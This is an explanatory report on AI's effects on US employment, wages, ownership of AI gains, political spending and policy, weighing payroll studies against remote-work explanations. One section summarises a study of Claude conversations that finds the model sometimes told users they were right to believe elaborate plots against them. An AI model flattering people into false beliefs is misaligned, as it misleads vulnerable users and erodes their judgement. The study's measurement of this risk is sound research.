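Unemployment can fall because people find work or because they stop looking for it. The US labour force, which includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 1.04 million in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so the number with jobs hardly changed. Economists say the labour force likely shrank because of retirement and tighter immigration. If AI were driving people out of the labour force, we might expect more people to want a job but not be looking for one. The number of such people fell by 547,000 in November, though one month doesn't establish a trend.

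For now, the AI boom is also creating manual jobs. Spending on data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier and about a third of 1% of GDP. Factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 after cutting 113,000 in 2025, and construction companies added 95,000 after cutting 4,000. Data centres explain only part of these gains. Many of the construction jobs will last only as long as companies keep building at this pace, because a finished data centre needs far fewer people.

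Average hourly pay rose 3% before inflation over the year to November, the smallest increase in nearly six years. After inflation, pay including benefits grew about half as fast as output per hour in the year to the third quarter. If consumer prices and the prices businesses charge rose equally, the labour share fell by about 0.6 percentage points that year, compared with an average of less than 0.2 points a year since the early 1950s. Even at the faster rate, the share would take more than twenty years to fall from 53% to 40%, and one year's change is weak evidence of the long-term rate.

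### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. In September 2023 only 3.7% said they did, according to Employ America, a research group that studies the labour market. The share has risen since, but *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the bureau changed its question in November 2025, so a comparison across that date reflects both growth in AI use and the new wording.

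Surveys of workers give much higher figures, with nearly half of workers saying they use AI. The figures can differ because a simple count of businesses gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000, and because people may use AI at work without their employer's knowledge. Neither figure shows how much work AI has taken over, since a lawyer who checks one paragraph with a chatbot and a company that replaces its whole call centre with AI both count as users.

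### The gap among young workers

The strongest evidence that AI may already be reducing employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, then compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with that in June 2026.

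Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little.

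The 19% figure compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it isn't the share of young people AI has put out of work. For every 100 jobs that young workers held in November 2022, the exposed occupations had about six fewer by June 2026 and the other occupations about four more. A young person who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss of six jobs per 100 amounts to at most 0.6% of all jobs in it. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

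Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers with older ones, because an industry that was simply doing badly should employ fewer people of every age. They also used records of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell where AI mostly did the task but showed no clear pattern where it mostly helped, which is what we would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

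Other evidence makes the cause less certain:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. In the main comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. But AI may be especially good at the things people learn at university, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.
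- **The pandemic.** The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points only reversed the earlier gain.
- **National surveys.** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in the government's American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than typical firms.

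Interest rates also began rising in 2022, but they seem to explain little of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early signs and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that this has led researchers to blame AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when the colleagues work from home. An employer with a remote team may therefore prefer someone who already knows the job.

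One study used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When analyzed separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work predicted about the same fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. By 2025, that share had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When the study included both measures in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

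They also found that, among employers with similar mixes of occupations, those that had advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, which also supports their argument.

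Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their payroll data. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, which include AI-exposed jobs such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't directly explain that gap.

The two teams may disagree because they use different data and define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler rely mostly on online CVs and identify junior workers by their position and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and age. A 24-year-old with three years' experience could count as junior by age but not by work history, and the reverse could be true of a 40-year-old starting a new career.

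The decline began before ChatGPT's release, so remote work is a better explanation for its start. But the decline continued through mid-2026, six years after offices emptied, which AI explains better, although employers might have taken years to adjust their hiring to remote work. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. Both remote work and AI probably contributed, but nobody has reliably measured how much of the decline each caused.

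It is unclear whether AI is raising unemployment among recent American graduates. In June 2026 the rate was 5.7% for those aged 22 to 27, against 4.1% for all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But recent graduates' position in the job market was already worsening before ChatGPT. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has also risen over three years for young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. That is reasonable for the market as a whole, but AI could still be making it harder for graduates to find work while something else weakens the market for everyone.

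### Who owns the gains

A few investors and companies own most of the leading AI developers. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charitable foundation kept about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Investment since then would have reduced these percentages. The foundation has a duty to serve humanity, but the public doesn't elect its directors and has no right to a dividend.

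Ownership of the large technology companies is wider than it would be if they were all private, because anyone with savings can buy shares, but it is still very unequal. If AI raised the value of all the shares that American households own by the same percentage, adding $1 trillion in total, the richest 1% would gain $540 billion, or about $160,000 per person, and the poorer half would gain $10 billion, or about $60 per person, based on figures that Trammell and Patel cite. People also gain as customers when an AI system gives them free medical or legal advice, but this doesn't provide them with an income.

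### Handing over judgement

Political influence is harder to measure than employment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for an early stage of losing it, in which people let AI systems decide what they believe and do. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the study, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

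They looked for three risks: that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, that the person would let the AI system make a moral judgement for them, and that they would let it make a personal decision for them. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

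The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the model told people they were right to believe in elaborate plots against them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rate of moderate or severe risk was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in those about software, which made up around 40% of the total.

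Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm as well as risk. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted or acted on false beliefs. In another 0.018%, people had acted on the model's advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, for example by sending a message it wrote and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people don't always come back to say what happened.

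The risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether this is because more vulnerable people began using Claude, because people grew more willing to confide in it, or for some other reason. Users rated the risky conversations higher than average, which is worrying because developers often use ratings to train their models. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's training tools favored such answers, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged them.

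This is very different from a loss of collective power. Sharma and colleagues define empowerment as seeing a situation accurately and acting on one's own values within it, so even a prisoner can be empowered. The citizens of a dictatorship could be fully empowered by this definition and still have no say in who governs them. Someone who lets Claude write a message to an ex-boyfriend may be less empowered in this sense, but can still vote, strike and sue.

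The two could become connected if people in power delegated their judgement in the same way. Sharma and colleagues mention that some British MPs appear to use AI to help write speeches. A politician can use a speechwriter without giving up any power, so the more important measure would be how often officials follow AI advice that they can't explain or wouldn't have chosen, which can't be determined from the conversations in this study.

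Campaign spending is a more direct sign of how AI wealth could affect politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million in commitments that opposes candidates who want stricter AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies will use their money to shape the law, and the companies have begun to try. But the companies disagree with one another, and they are still trying to win over voters rather than do without them.

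### What governments have done about income and ownership

Governments have done very little to prepare for a world in which wages no longer support most people. The American taxes on AI use that Wossnig describes were still proposals when he wrote in June 2026. He explains that governments might eventually need similar taxes because they could lose revenue when companies replace workers with AI. Across the OECD, taxes take about a third of the cost of employing someone, so if a company spends $60,000 on a worker, the state gets about $20,000. If the company replaces the worker with an AI system that costs $20,000 and pays 25% tax on the $40,000 it saves, the state gets $10,000, plus whatever it can collect from the AI system's supplier.

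A few laws give people income or capital, although AI was not the reason for them. The tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 offers $1,000 in an investment account to American children born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American share prices, and families generally can't withdraw it before the child turns 18. This is a very small version of universal basic capital. At a 5% annual return after inflation, the original $1,000 would be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. The young adult could then spend it all, whereas Growiec and colleagues want stakes that nobody can sell.

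In late 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying its resident citizens about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped to finance, so the payments depend partly on an arrangement with a much more powerful country.

The American government also owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the company in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already promised. At the purchase price, the stake was worth about $26 per American, but Americans receive no dividends from it.

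Recent state laws on AI mostly concern safety. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither gives the public a share of the profits. SB 53 also includes plans for a public computing cluster, which could give researchers and small companies access to compute, but only if the state pays for it. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy and reserved the work for licensed people. This is a small example of the protected jobs that Korinek and Suh describe.

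### What experts and the public expect

Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could remove a large share of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment above 10% within a few years. Ten percent of the present American labour force is about 17 million people, compared with 6.9 million unemployed in November 2026. His forecast has not come true so far, but the period it covers has not ended.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Of the adults, 64% expected fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. The experts know more about the technology, but they are not necessarily better at predicting what employers will do with it, and many of them earn their living from AI. The question also covered only the number of jobs. Someone could expect half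 of all jobs to disappear and still think everyone would live well on dividends or public payments.

Forecasts of full automation depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same about every occupation, and the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many experts had no settled view. They also answered before today's AI systems existed, and would probably give earlier dates now.

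### The speed of change and where it leads

The figures are most useful for showing how fast things have changed so far. The employment gap among young workers, measured the same way both times, grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. This is fast for a labour market, but we can't tell from it whether the gap will stop at 25% or spread to everyone. Employers could produce these numbers by replacing beginners while intending to keep experts, or by starting to replace both.

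So far, employers have hired fewer beginners, while experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs and pay. The second possibility would become more likely if companies began dismissing experienced workers or cutting their pay, because the effects would no longer be limited to beginners. Rising unemployment during rapid output growth would be more serious, because companies would be producing more without needing the people they had let go. Neither had happened on a large scale in the United States by the end of 2026.
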